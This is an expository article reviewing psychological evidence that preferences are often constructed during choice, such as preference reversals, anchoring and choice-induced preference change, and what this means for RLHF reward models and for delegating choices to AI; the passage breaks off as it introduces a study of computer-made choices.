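# Constructed preferences: whether wants exist before people choose, and what delegation to AI would leave to learn from

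## What it means to want something before choosing it

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, such as tea over coffee, or a small flat in town over a large one outside it. Standard economics treats people as having preferences before they choose. From the 1970s onwards, psychologists who study decisions gathered evidence that people often have no ranking until a question or a choice makes them form one. They call a ranking formed this way, rather than retrieved from memory, a constructed preference. The disagreement now matters in practice because AI systems learn what people want partly from the choices people make, and have started to make some of those choices themselves.

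Someone buying her first pair of hiking boots walks into the shop knowing her size, her budget and that she would like brown. She does not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs (the rubber blocks on the sole) affects which ground she can safely walk on. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a buyer like this to argue that AI shopping assistants wrongly treat their users as experts who could state every requirement if pressed. An hour later, the buyer leaves with a wide boot with deep lugs and says she prefers it to the narrow one beside it. Did she already have that preference before she entered the shop?

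A woman who goes to buy hiking boots with a budget in mind clearly has part of her preference before she chooses. She has no view about lugs, the ridges on the sole, and could not have one yet. But she already wants not to slip on wet rock, and her feet are already wide, so perhaps her preference follows from what she brings with her and the shop only supplies facts. Or perhaps five pairs would serve her equally well, and she comes to prefer one because the shop assistant happens to bring it out last.

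### The vocabulary

Utility is the number economists give an option to show where it stands in a person's ranking, with higher numbers for preferred options. An early version of the idea appears in Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 remark, quoted in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022), that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, so the price of a thing cannot determine what it is worth to somebody. Numbers can represent a ranking only if it is complete (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

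A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. A stated preference is one the person reports in words, ratings or prices. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference. The word "revealed" suggests that the preference was there, hidden, before the choice, but the formal theory does not need that assumption. Gravelle and Rees, in a textbook that Kacelnik and colleagues quote, build the theory of consumer choice on choice and indifference alone and call the concept of utility unnecessary. The theory does require a person's choices to be consistent enough for one set of numbers to describe them all.

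Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, calls it fundamental to theories of rational choice. Weight meets this requirement, since the heavier of two stones comes out heavier whether someone compares them on a pan balance or weighs each separately. Slovic reports that preferences often fail the equivalent test. For example, people will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. A settled preference is one that stays the same across ways of asking and over time.

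### Three umpires

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to lay out the possible views of what values are. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic opens his review with the same joke.

The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values already exist, as body temperature does, and that people read their own as best they can, though they may misread them. The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last umpire represents the view that people commonly form a value in the process of being asked for it. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted this last view best.

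Slovic agrees, within limits. He says that people *often* construct preferences, and he has in mind important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices about gambles, jobs, homes and surgery. He argues that people have no "master list" to read from when they make these choices. His examples don't include choices like the coffee somebody has ordered every morning for ten years. When economists survey people on what a wetland or cleaner air is worth to them, they hope to uncover a value that already exists. In 1993, Slovic and two colleagues recommended that survey designers work as architects rather than archaeologists, helping respondents build a value they could defend.

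### Two senses of "constructed", and one of "discovered"

*Values and preferences* (Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that preferences are constructed. The first is that a preference changes with its context. The paper argues that preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of judging and choosing. For instance, a person's goals shape her preferences, and her goals shift with her circumstances. The second meaning is that a person calculates her preference while choosing. Many preferences are constructed in this sense, and the useful question is how much the person calculates, which depends on her goals, mental limits and experience.

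Calculating a preference at the moment of choice and being influenced by the context are separate things, and either can happen without the other. Few people have memorized the product of 17 and 24, yet everyone who multiplies correctly gets 408. Similarly, a boot buyer who scores each pair on width, weight and price, and never changes how much each one matters, arrives at a ranking she never held before and would reach again tomorrow in a different shop.

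The reverse case comes from starlings. Kacelnik and colleagues describe an experiment in which birds learned that certain signals led to food after a fixed delay. In one setting, a bird met a 5-second signal and a 10-second signal; in another, it met a different 10-second signal and a 20-second one. The signals came one at a time, so the birds never had to choose. When the experimenters later offered the two 10-second signals side by side, the birds preferred the one they had learned alongside the 20-second signal, where it had been the better option. The delays were the same and nothing about the moment of choice favoured either signal, so the birds must have attached the values earlier, while learning. In related experiments, birds preferred signals they had learned about when hungry, and how hungry they were when choosing made no difference. Kacelnik and colleagues conclude that a preference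 can exist in latent form before any choice, and that the choice then merely expresses it. Their claim is about laboratory animals that have met each option many times. A person who has never worn a hiking boot is in a different position, but the result does show that a preference can depend on context without being made at the moment of choice.

A person can want something before choosing even if her choice depends on how the options are described. Patients view a treatment more favorably when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, though the two descriptions are logically equivalent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that speakers tend to talk about survival when survival is better than usual, and that listeners pick this up. On that account, the patient wanted to live all along,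 and the wording changed only her belief about the treatment. They add that rationality does not require anyone to have a ready-made utility for every object in the world, so a person can construct a preference and still be coherent.

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson argue that people answer a question about preference by searching memory for past reactions to similar things. This view falls between the idea that people consult a fixed list of preferences and the idea that they start from nothing each time. What people retrieve depends on what they ask themselves first and on what is easy to recall. Recalling something can also change the memory, so asking people for a preference may change it.

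A discovered preference already existed, but the person learned of it only through experience. For example, the buyer tries on a wide boot and realises that narrow shoes have been pinching her for years. Writers do not always distinguish discovery from construction. Saracay and colleagues say in their title that agents should help users construct preferences, but their formal model gives the simulated shopper a target item from the start, and that item's features fix all the shopper's preferences. The conversation only adds to the features on which the shopper has an opinion, so by the definitions above the shopper is discovering preferences.

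### Telling them apart

These views lead to different expectations about what people will do, and the experiments on preference can be sorted by them.

| If the preference is … | Asked again the same way | Asked in an equivalent way | After trying the options in another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| known directly | same answer | same answer | same answer |
| present, but reported with error | answers scatter around one ranking | methods may differ in bias; correcting for it recovers one ranking | same ranking, give or take the error |
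| present, but undiscovered | answers wander early and settle later | methods disagree early and agree later | different routes end at the same ranking |
| calculated from fixed aims | same answer, perhaps faster | same answer, unless the method changes beliefs or what comes to mind | same ranking once the person has the same facts |
| created by the asking | the earlier answer may stick | the ranking follows the method, and no correction reconciles them | different routes can end at different rankings |

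The body-temperature view is hard to refute. Whenever two methods disagree, its defender can call one of them biased, just as a doctor would with two thermometers. This explains the disagreement only if the defender can measure the bias separately and use it to predict new cases. Unstable early answers are also weak evidence, since a person who has yet to discover a preference and a person who has none will both waver. Lasting preferences are better evidence. If two novices with similar feet and plans try the same boots in opposite orders and end up with different lasting favourites, it becomes difficult to argue that they discovered preferences they already had.

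One person's preferences can fall in different rows of the table. The boot buyer knew her budget directly, may have discovered that she likes a wide fit, and perhaps had no preference between the last two pairs until she picked one.

### How AI systems learn from choices

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their choices, ratings, words or other behaviour. A widely used form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read a prompt and two replies from a language model and mark the better reply. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. Developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, connect this practice to the economists' idea of revealed preference.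 They find a similar assumption behind recommender systems, many of which treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one the user finds most rewarding.

A standard formula links the numbers to the choices. Write uA and uB for the values of options A and B to the person choosing. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where P is the probability that the person picks A, and exp is the exponential function. If the two values are equal, the probability is one half. If A is ahead by 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time; if by 2, about 88%; if by 3, about 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding 10 to both values changes nothing. Value learning runs the formula backwards: someone who picks A in 73 of 100 choices must value it about 1 more than B. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, from a paper of 1952. Economists know it as a logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement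 Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the training of a reward model as the estimation of just such a choice model. A common variant multiplies the gap by a number β that stands for how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the better option.

In this formula, a person's values exist before the choice and stay fixed, and only the act of choosing varies. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, where a single reward function yields the choice probabilities for every prompt and every pair of replies. The function has no term for the day, the wording of the question, or what the person chose a minute ago. The chooser is like the umpire who calls them as he sees them and errs only at random. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that much AI research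 implicitly treats preferences as stable, internally stored and merely revealed by choice, despite decades of contrary evidence from psychology and economics.

The assumption could fail without anyone noticing. A woman might slightly prefer boot A and pick it three times in four, wherever she shops. A man might take whichever boot is at eye level, which is boot A in three shops out of four. Both records give a gap of about 1.1. If the shops rearrange their shelves, the formula will still predict the woman's choices but not the man's. A modeller could add a term for shelf position, but only after suspecting that it matters.

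Real training data contain such cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, 16.7% of paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

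Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply conflicting scores. They attributed 25 to the absence of any preference and 14 to a preference constructed on the spot. This classification is less certain than the conflicts themselves because it rests largely on content. A greeting offers little to have a preference about, while a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity can strike the same reader as balanced one day and evasive the next. The 44 cases also don't show how common absent or constructed preferences are, since all of them involved conflicting scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard assumption holds reasonably well when one reply is clearly better than the other. They expect problems with unfamiliar questions and questions of value, where Slovic also expected people to construct their answers.

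Delegation means letting an AI system select the option rather than asking it for information. If the boot buyer had told an assistant to order her a pair, would she have ended the day with any preference about width or lugs? And if most people delegated most of their choices, would they have fewer settled preferences for AI systems to learn from?

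## How a preference is put together during a choice

Whether the boot buyer would lose anything by delegating depends on what happens while a person chooses. Psychologists have studied this mostly with gambles, because a gamble has only a few parts and an experimenter can change them one at a time.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets such as this one:

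| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4, with a 99% chance | $1, with a 1% chance | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16, with a 33% chance | $2, with a 67% chance | $3.94 |

Expected value is the average result per play over a very large number of plays. For the safe bet it is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95, and the two bets' expected values differ by only a cent.

In the first experiment, 173 students said whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. They had chosen the safe bet 51% of the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked more for the long shot they had turned down. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot and asking more for the safe bet, was rare. The students were not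 indifferent between the bets. On a four-step scale of how strongly they preferred their choice, they averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

Fitting the standard value-learning formula to these choices would put the two bets almost level, with the safe bet ahead by 0.04. Fitting it to the prices, with the higher-priced bet counted as the preferred one, would put the long shot ahead by about 2.

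Random error alone can't explain the reversals between students' choices and their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether each student could have had one true ranking of the bets and sometimes misreported it. Their model had one error rate for choosing, another for pricing, and a probability p that a student truly preferred the safe bet. They then calculated the value of p × (1 − p) needed to produce the students' answers, which came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in their three experiments. No value of p fits these results, because p × (1 − p) is never more than 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half.

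Reversals became less common when students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, but the rate among those who had chosen the safe bet was still 51%. In the last experiment, 14 students played for real money. They saw every pair three times, and before the final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. The reversal rate was 56%.

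The experimenter then interviewed 11 of the 14 and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter described a "money pump". In this scheme, the experimenter sells the student the long shot at the student's own high price, swaps it for the safe bet the student would rather play, and buys that back at the student's own lower price. The student is now poorer, and the experimenter has both bets again and can repeat the trades. The other two students refused to change any answers.

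Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment at a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1973). Slovic reports that for one pair of bets, each worth nine chips on average, gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. For this pair, a gambler's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet he would price higher.

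In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested preference reversals, wanting "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 criticisms and possible flaws, one of which was that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment, so they had economists run it. They also added special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and let people say they were indifferent. The reversals remained under all these variations (Collins and James, 2015).

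Markets had more effect. According to Slovic, two later teams eliminated reversals in market settings by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James say only that one of these teams, Cox and Grether, reduced them. People who think preferences are discovered can take this as a sign that the traders gradually found out what the bets were worth to them. But prices and choices would also agree if the traders had simply learned that inconsistency was expensive and brought one answer into line with the other.

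### Weights that depend on the question

Someone who chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot may have circular preferences, or may have mispriced a bet. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) describes a way to tell which. Say a woman chose the safe bet, then priced it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. She is then asked to choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. If she takes the long shot over the $5, and the $5 over the safe bet, her preferences are circular, because she had already chosen the safe bet over the long shot. By Slovic's account, only 10% of the reversals were circular, while nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

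Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested why people overprice the long shot. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The safe bet's $4 needs almost no adjustment, but the long shot's $16 needs a lot, and people don't adjust it enough. They don't have this starting point when they choose between two bets side by side. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this explanation. When the long shot's prize was much larger than the safe bet's, people more often priced the long shot higher, but they chose it no less often. The size of the possible losses was correlated with which bet people chose, but not with which bet they priced higher.

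Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, put the idea more generally: an attribute counts for more when it matches the scale on which people answer. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had published a family of models in 1988, known as contingent weighting, in which the trade-off between attributes depends on the kind of answer people have to give. A stripped-down version, which ignores the losses, shows how this can reverse a ranking:

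score = w × (chance of winning) + (1 − w) × (prize as a fraction of $16)

If the weight w on the chance of winning is 0.6 when people choose, the safe bet scores 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.69 and the long shot scores 0.60, so people choose the safe bet. If w drops to 0.4 when they set a price, because pricing draws their attention to money, the safe bet scores 0.55 and the long shot scores 0.73.

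If reversals happen because prices and prizes are both in money, there should be fewer of them when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and his colleagues used prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals should also occur without gambling, wherever one attribute is a sum of money. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but put a higher cash price on the later one 75% of the time.

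These results partly support the body-temperature view, because researchers can identify this bias separately and use it to predict new cases. But choosing is also biased, so it can't serve as the accurate measure of preference. When people had to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

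Slovic's explanation is that people can easily justify a choice by saying "it saves more lives", whereas filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money. In *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999) hypothesize that the difference comes from the goal of the task, with people giving the most important attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal.

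Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) disputed the idea that the weights change, reporting data that contingent weighting could not fit. They proposed that people keep the same subjective values for odds and amounts and change only how they combine them. Under certain conditions, people add the two when they rate how attractive a bet is and multiply them when they set a price. If the weights change, a person has no fixed rate of exchange between odds and money to recover. But if only the rule of combination changes, an analyst who knew both rules could work back from either set of answers to the same underlying values.

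### Questions put to memory

If people answer from memory, as Weber and Johnson argue, the task can determine which question they ask themselves first, usually without their noticing. A woman selling her house starts with its merits, while a buyer may start with its faults.

The order matters because recalling one set of facts makes competing facts harder to recall for a while. People who have just moved house may be about to remember their new phone number, then forget it when somebody reads out the old one. Similarly, the seller who has just listed the garden, the light and the quiet street has trouble thinking of the damp.

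In the 1980s, Stephen Hoch asked people to list reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not, and varied which list they wrote first. The first list was usually longer, and people who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. When Hoch put a delay between the lists and the prediction, the list written last had more influence. Weber and Johnson take this as support for their account, since interference in memory soon wears off. A settled wish to buy, or a wish to look consistent, would not obviously produce that switch.

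Hoch measured what people predicted they would do rather than what they bought. The participants supplied all the reasons themselves, and the order of the questions changed which of those reasons they had in mind when they answered. On this account, people put a preference together at the time of answering, from reasons they already had.

### Evidence that builds up until one option wins

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes the assembly moment by moment. The chooser's attention wanders among the possible outcomes, and each one she imagines adds to or subtracts from the strength of her preference for each option. She chooses the first option whose strength reaches a threshold. For two options, i and j, the updating rule is

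Zi(t + h) = s × Zi(t) − c × Zj(t) + vi(t + h)

Here Zi(t) is the strength of preference for option i at time t, and h is a short step of time. The number s sets how much of the earlier strength carries over, and c sets how strongly the options compete. The last term, vi, is the momentary advantage of option i, which is how good it seems at that moment minus the average for both options.

If we ignore the 1% chance of losing the safe bet, that bet always seems worth 4. The long shot seems worth 16 when the chooser imagines winning it and −2 when she imagines losing. The safe bet's momentary advantage over the average of the two bets is then 4 − 10 = −6 in the first case and 4 − 1 = +3 in the second. If she imagines winning a third of the time, as the odds suggest, these values average to zero in the long run.

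But she doesn't wait for the long run. Let s be 0.9, c be 0 and the threshold be 5, with both strengths starting at zero. If her thoughts run lose, lose, win, the safe bet's strength rises to 3 and then to 0.9 × 3 + 3 = 5.7, so she chooses it before she pictures the $16. If the same thoughts run win, lose, lose, the long shot's strength reaches 6 at the first step, so she chooses that instead. The value she puts on each outcome is the same in both cases.

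A person in a hurry sets a lower threshold, so early thoughts count for more and the choice can change. The theory also explains an effect that the standard formula of value learning can't. When people are offered a third option that resembles one of the first two but is plainly worse, they become more likely to choose the one it resembles. In the theory, similar options compete most, so c is larger between them. The worse option has a negative strength, and subtracting a negative number raises the strength of the similar, better option. This boost builds up over time, so the effect should grow as people deliberate for longer, and experiments have found that it does.

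### Ratings that drift towards the winner

In decision field theory, a person's attention shifts while she chooses, but the value she places on each outcome stays fixed. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that these values can also change.

Experimenters asked 80 students to imagine that they were waiting for job offers, and to rate how desirable and how important various features would be. Later the students received two offers. One had a short commute and a private office, but low pay and little holiday. The other had better pay and more holiday, but a long commute and a cubicle. One job was in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and the experimenters varied which was which between groups. The location swayed most of the choices. It also went with a change in how students rated the other features,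 even though a lively neighbourhood has no logical bearing on how nice it is to have an office. Students who took the job with the short commute and the office now rated its good points more highly than before, and the other job's good points lower.

Simon and colleagues explain this with a network in which options and features are linked in both directions. A feature someone likes strengthens the option that has it. The stronger option then strengthens its own features and weakens its rival's, and this repeats until the network settles with nearly all the features favoring one option. That would explain why the students felt so sure of their choice between two jobs with evenly matched pros and cons.

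People might also adjust their ratings after choosing, to feel better about the choice, so the second experiment tried to detect the shift before they chose. The jobs no longer differed in location, and students were told to hold off deciding because one of the employers might be about to disappear in a takeover. They rated the features again while they waited. The ratings had already shifted reliably among students who went on to choose the better-paid job but had barely moved among those who chose the other job, so the evidence for a shift before commitment comes from only one of the two groups.

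The second experiment also provides evidence for the other side of the argument, that people have leanings before they choose. Students who would later choose the job with the office already differed from the others before they had heard of either job. On a scale where higher scores favour that job, they averaged 0.06 and the others −0.07. By the end the averages were 0.11 and −0.27, so the gap nearly tripled as the students made their choice.

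### Arbitrary first prices, orderly later ones

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an unrelated number could affect how much people would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students six products, including chocolates, two wines, a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

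Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person arrives with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. A price of $25 falls inside the range, so her existing wants don't determine whether she'll pay it, and she says yes for whatever reason. She then bases later answers on that one. If the ordinary bottle is worth at least $25, a rare one must be worth more. Her later answers will be orderly enough for an economist to draw a smooth demand curve through them.

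Wine has a market price that students might have been trying to guess, so the later experiments used an unpleasant noise. Students listened to 30 seconds of it and said whether they would hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. Then they named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. Over nine rounds, during which students heard the noise again whenever their price was low enough, the two groups' prices did not converge.

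The groups also stayed apart in an auction. Bids within each market moved closer together, but towards a price that depended on the number its bidders had all started with. In another experiment, students heard three different noises, each paired with a different starting number. The first number influenced their last price more than the most recent one did.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects of this size. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same kind of manipulation and found very weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and got a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. They argued from this case for caution about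 striking first results in general. If 100 of every 1,000 new hypotheses are true, experiments detect 80 of those, and 5% of the 900 false ones pass the usual test by luck, then 45 of the 125 positive findings are wrong, which is more than a third.

Chance seems unlikely to explain the original results, because several passed far stricter statistical tests than usual. An arbitrary number probably does affect what people will pay for some goods, but by less than the first experiments suggested, and the size of the effect depends on the goods and the procedure. The threefold gap in what students would pay for a keyboard is therefore not a reliable guide to how little people know, before they are asked, about what a good is worth to them.

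The warning about orderly answers still applies even if the effect is small. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of a thing when its price rose. Consistent choices therefore don't prove that anybody wanted anything in particular beforehand, and that includes the choices of the traders whose reversals disappeared in experimental markets.

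### What the procedure did not change

In all these experiments, people's answers depend on the procedure, but not on the procedure alone. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real money, students who had chosen the long shot priced it higher than the safe bet 89% of the time, while those who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. Something about the bets, or about the students, carried over from one task to the other.

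In one of the noise experiments, students made their starting price from the first three digits of their social security numbers. Those with high numbers then asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers for $3.55. At the end, Ariely and colleagues asked them to rank the noise among other annoyances. On average, the students ranked it just below missing a bus by a few seconds and well above running out of toothpaste at night. Although they had no settled idea of what five minutes of the noise was worth in dollars, the starting number had no detectable effect on where they ranked it.

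## How choosing changes what people like

While students in Simon and colleagues' experiment were still deciding between two job offers, their ratings shifted towards the one they eventually chose. Psychologists have spent longer studying what happens after a choice. A woman torn between two pairs of boots may like hers more a week after choosing, and the other pair less, without having learned anything about either. If her choice caused the change, psychologists call it choice-induced preference change. Choosing would then have given her a preference she didn't have before, one she might never form if something else chose for her.

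### Rate, choose, rate again

Jack Brehm ran the first experiment of this kind in 1956. In his design, known as the free-choice paradigm, people rate how much they like a set of things, such as household objects. They then choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. Typically the rating of the chosen object rises and the rating of the rejected one falls. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and they measure it by adding the rise to the fall. If someone's rating goes from 5 to 6 for the kettle she chose and from 5 to 4.5 for the toaster she rejected, the spread is 1.5.

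Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance offered an explanation. People who picked the kettle are uncomfortable knowing that the toaster had good points and the kettle had bad ones, so they revise their opinions of both. Over the next fifty years, dozens of experiments found spreading, including some with amnesic patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

### How ratings can spread when no preference changes

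In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's design would produce spreading even in people whose preferences never changed.

Suppose a man's true liking for a Monet poster is 5.5 on a ten-point scale, and his true liking for a Chagall is 4.5. The scale takes only whole numbers, so he rates the Monet 5 half the time and 6 the other half, and the Chagall 4 or 5. One time in four he gives both a 5. The experimenter is looking for pairs with equal ratings, so this is when she asks him to choose. Say he takes the Monet 80% of the time. When he rates the posters again, the luck that made the first ratings equal has no reason to repeat itself, and on average he gives the Monet 5.5 and the Chagall 4.5. If he chose the Monet, the gap has grown from 0 to 1 in favour of his choice. If he chose the Chagall, it has grown from 0 to 1 against his choice. The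 average spread is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The man liked each poster exactly as much at the end as at the start. His choice only helped the experimenter see which of two equally rated posters he had preferred all along.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a 2007 experiment that used choices instead of second ratings. Children picked one sticker (A) over another (B), and then chose between B and a third sticker (C) that they had rated the same. They took B only 37% of the time. The experimenters expected 50% if preferences hadn't changed, so they concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and C is ahead of B in two of these three rankings. Children with stable preferences should therefore take B about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

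Chen and Risen then measured how much spreading occurs before any choice. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints, and later ranked them again. Half chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints spread by 2.20 places. In the second group, the prints they would later choose and reject had already spread by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

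In that experiment, students had only about an 8% chance of receiving the print they picked, so perhaps they had little to feel uncomfortable about. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the two rankings and 0.94 for those who chose after both. This one-place difference may be a real effect of choosing, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06).

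Chen and Risen also gave a mathematical proof that the free-choice design always produces positive spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong. It assumes that the gap between a person's second ratings of two things will, on average, equal the gap between their first ratings. But a large first gap is often partly due to chance. In one of their examples, one option has a true value between 1 and 3, the other has a true value between 2 and 4, and a rating can be off by one point either way. First ratings of 0 and 5 are then possible only if the true values are 1 and 4. The second ratings will be 3 apart on average, so a person who chooses the better option will show an average spread of −2.

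Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the false spread is always positive when the first ratings are equal, so the example of the two posters still holds. They still think the older experiments are informative taken together. If the flaw explained all the results, they argue, some experiments should have found negative spreading, unless those results went unpublished. But experimenters testing dissonance usually picked pairs with close ratings, for which the flaw tends to produce positive spreading. Chen and Risen's students also showed positive spreading before choosing, and that result doesn't depend on the proof.

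### What remains without the flaw

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing people who rate the options, choose, and rate them again with people who rate them twice before choosing, as Chen and Risen did, or by making sure that the choice carries no information about what people already liked. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) pooled four early studies that used such methods. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional experiments.

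Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined a much larger pool of 43 studies with 2,191 people, all using designs that avoid the flaw. They estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is between the previous two figures, and found no evidence that journals had inflated it by leaving out studies that found no effect. If two groups differ by that much, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. So choosing seems to change what people like, by about two-thirds as much as the older experiments suggested.

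Choosing can change preferences even in people with little experience of making decisions. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. Their preferences changed after a choice much as adults' do, and neither attraction to novelty nor existing attitudes towards the options could explain the change.

### Defending a face one turned down

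Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used a card trick to separate what people chose from what they believed they had chosen. Forty people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For six pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, she had secretly swapped the cards, so people received the face they had rejected. They noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned when questioned at the end. For the other swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

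Participants later chose from all the pairs again, this time without swaps. They picked the same face as before 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap the first time, but only 56.6% of the time if there had been one. For swaps they had missed, the figure was 43.8%, so they now picked the face they had originally rejected more often than not. The 56.6% is the safer number because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they have little preference between the faces. At the end, participants rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated their original choices 1.2 points higher than the rejected faces where there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher where there had.

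People had also spent longer looking at the rejected face after a swap, and familiarity alone can increase liking. To test this, Johansson and colleagues openly handed 20 other people a face they had rejected and asked them to look at it for ten seconds. They later stuck with their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 61% in a new group that experienced the swap. Familiarity therefore can't account for the whole effect. But people in the swap groups had also argued aloud for the face they were holding, and the experiments can't separate the effect of believing they had chosen it from the effect of arguing for it.

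A preference can apparently be stable when nothing disturbs it and still be easy to reverse. People repeated their choices 93% of the time, which suggests settled preferences, but a few seconds of misdirection reversed many of them. This happened even though the experimenters had selected pairs of faces in which independent raters found one more attractive than the other.

### When a computer makes the choice

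*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) compared choices that people thought they had made with choices a computer made for them. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of delegation.

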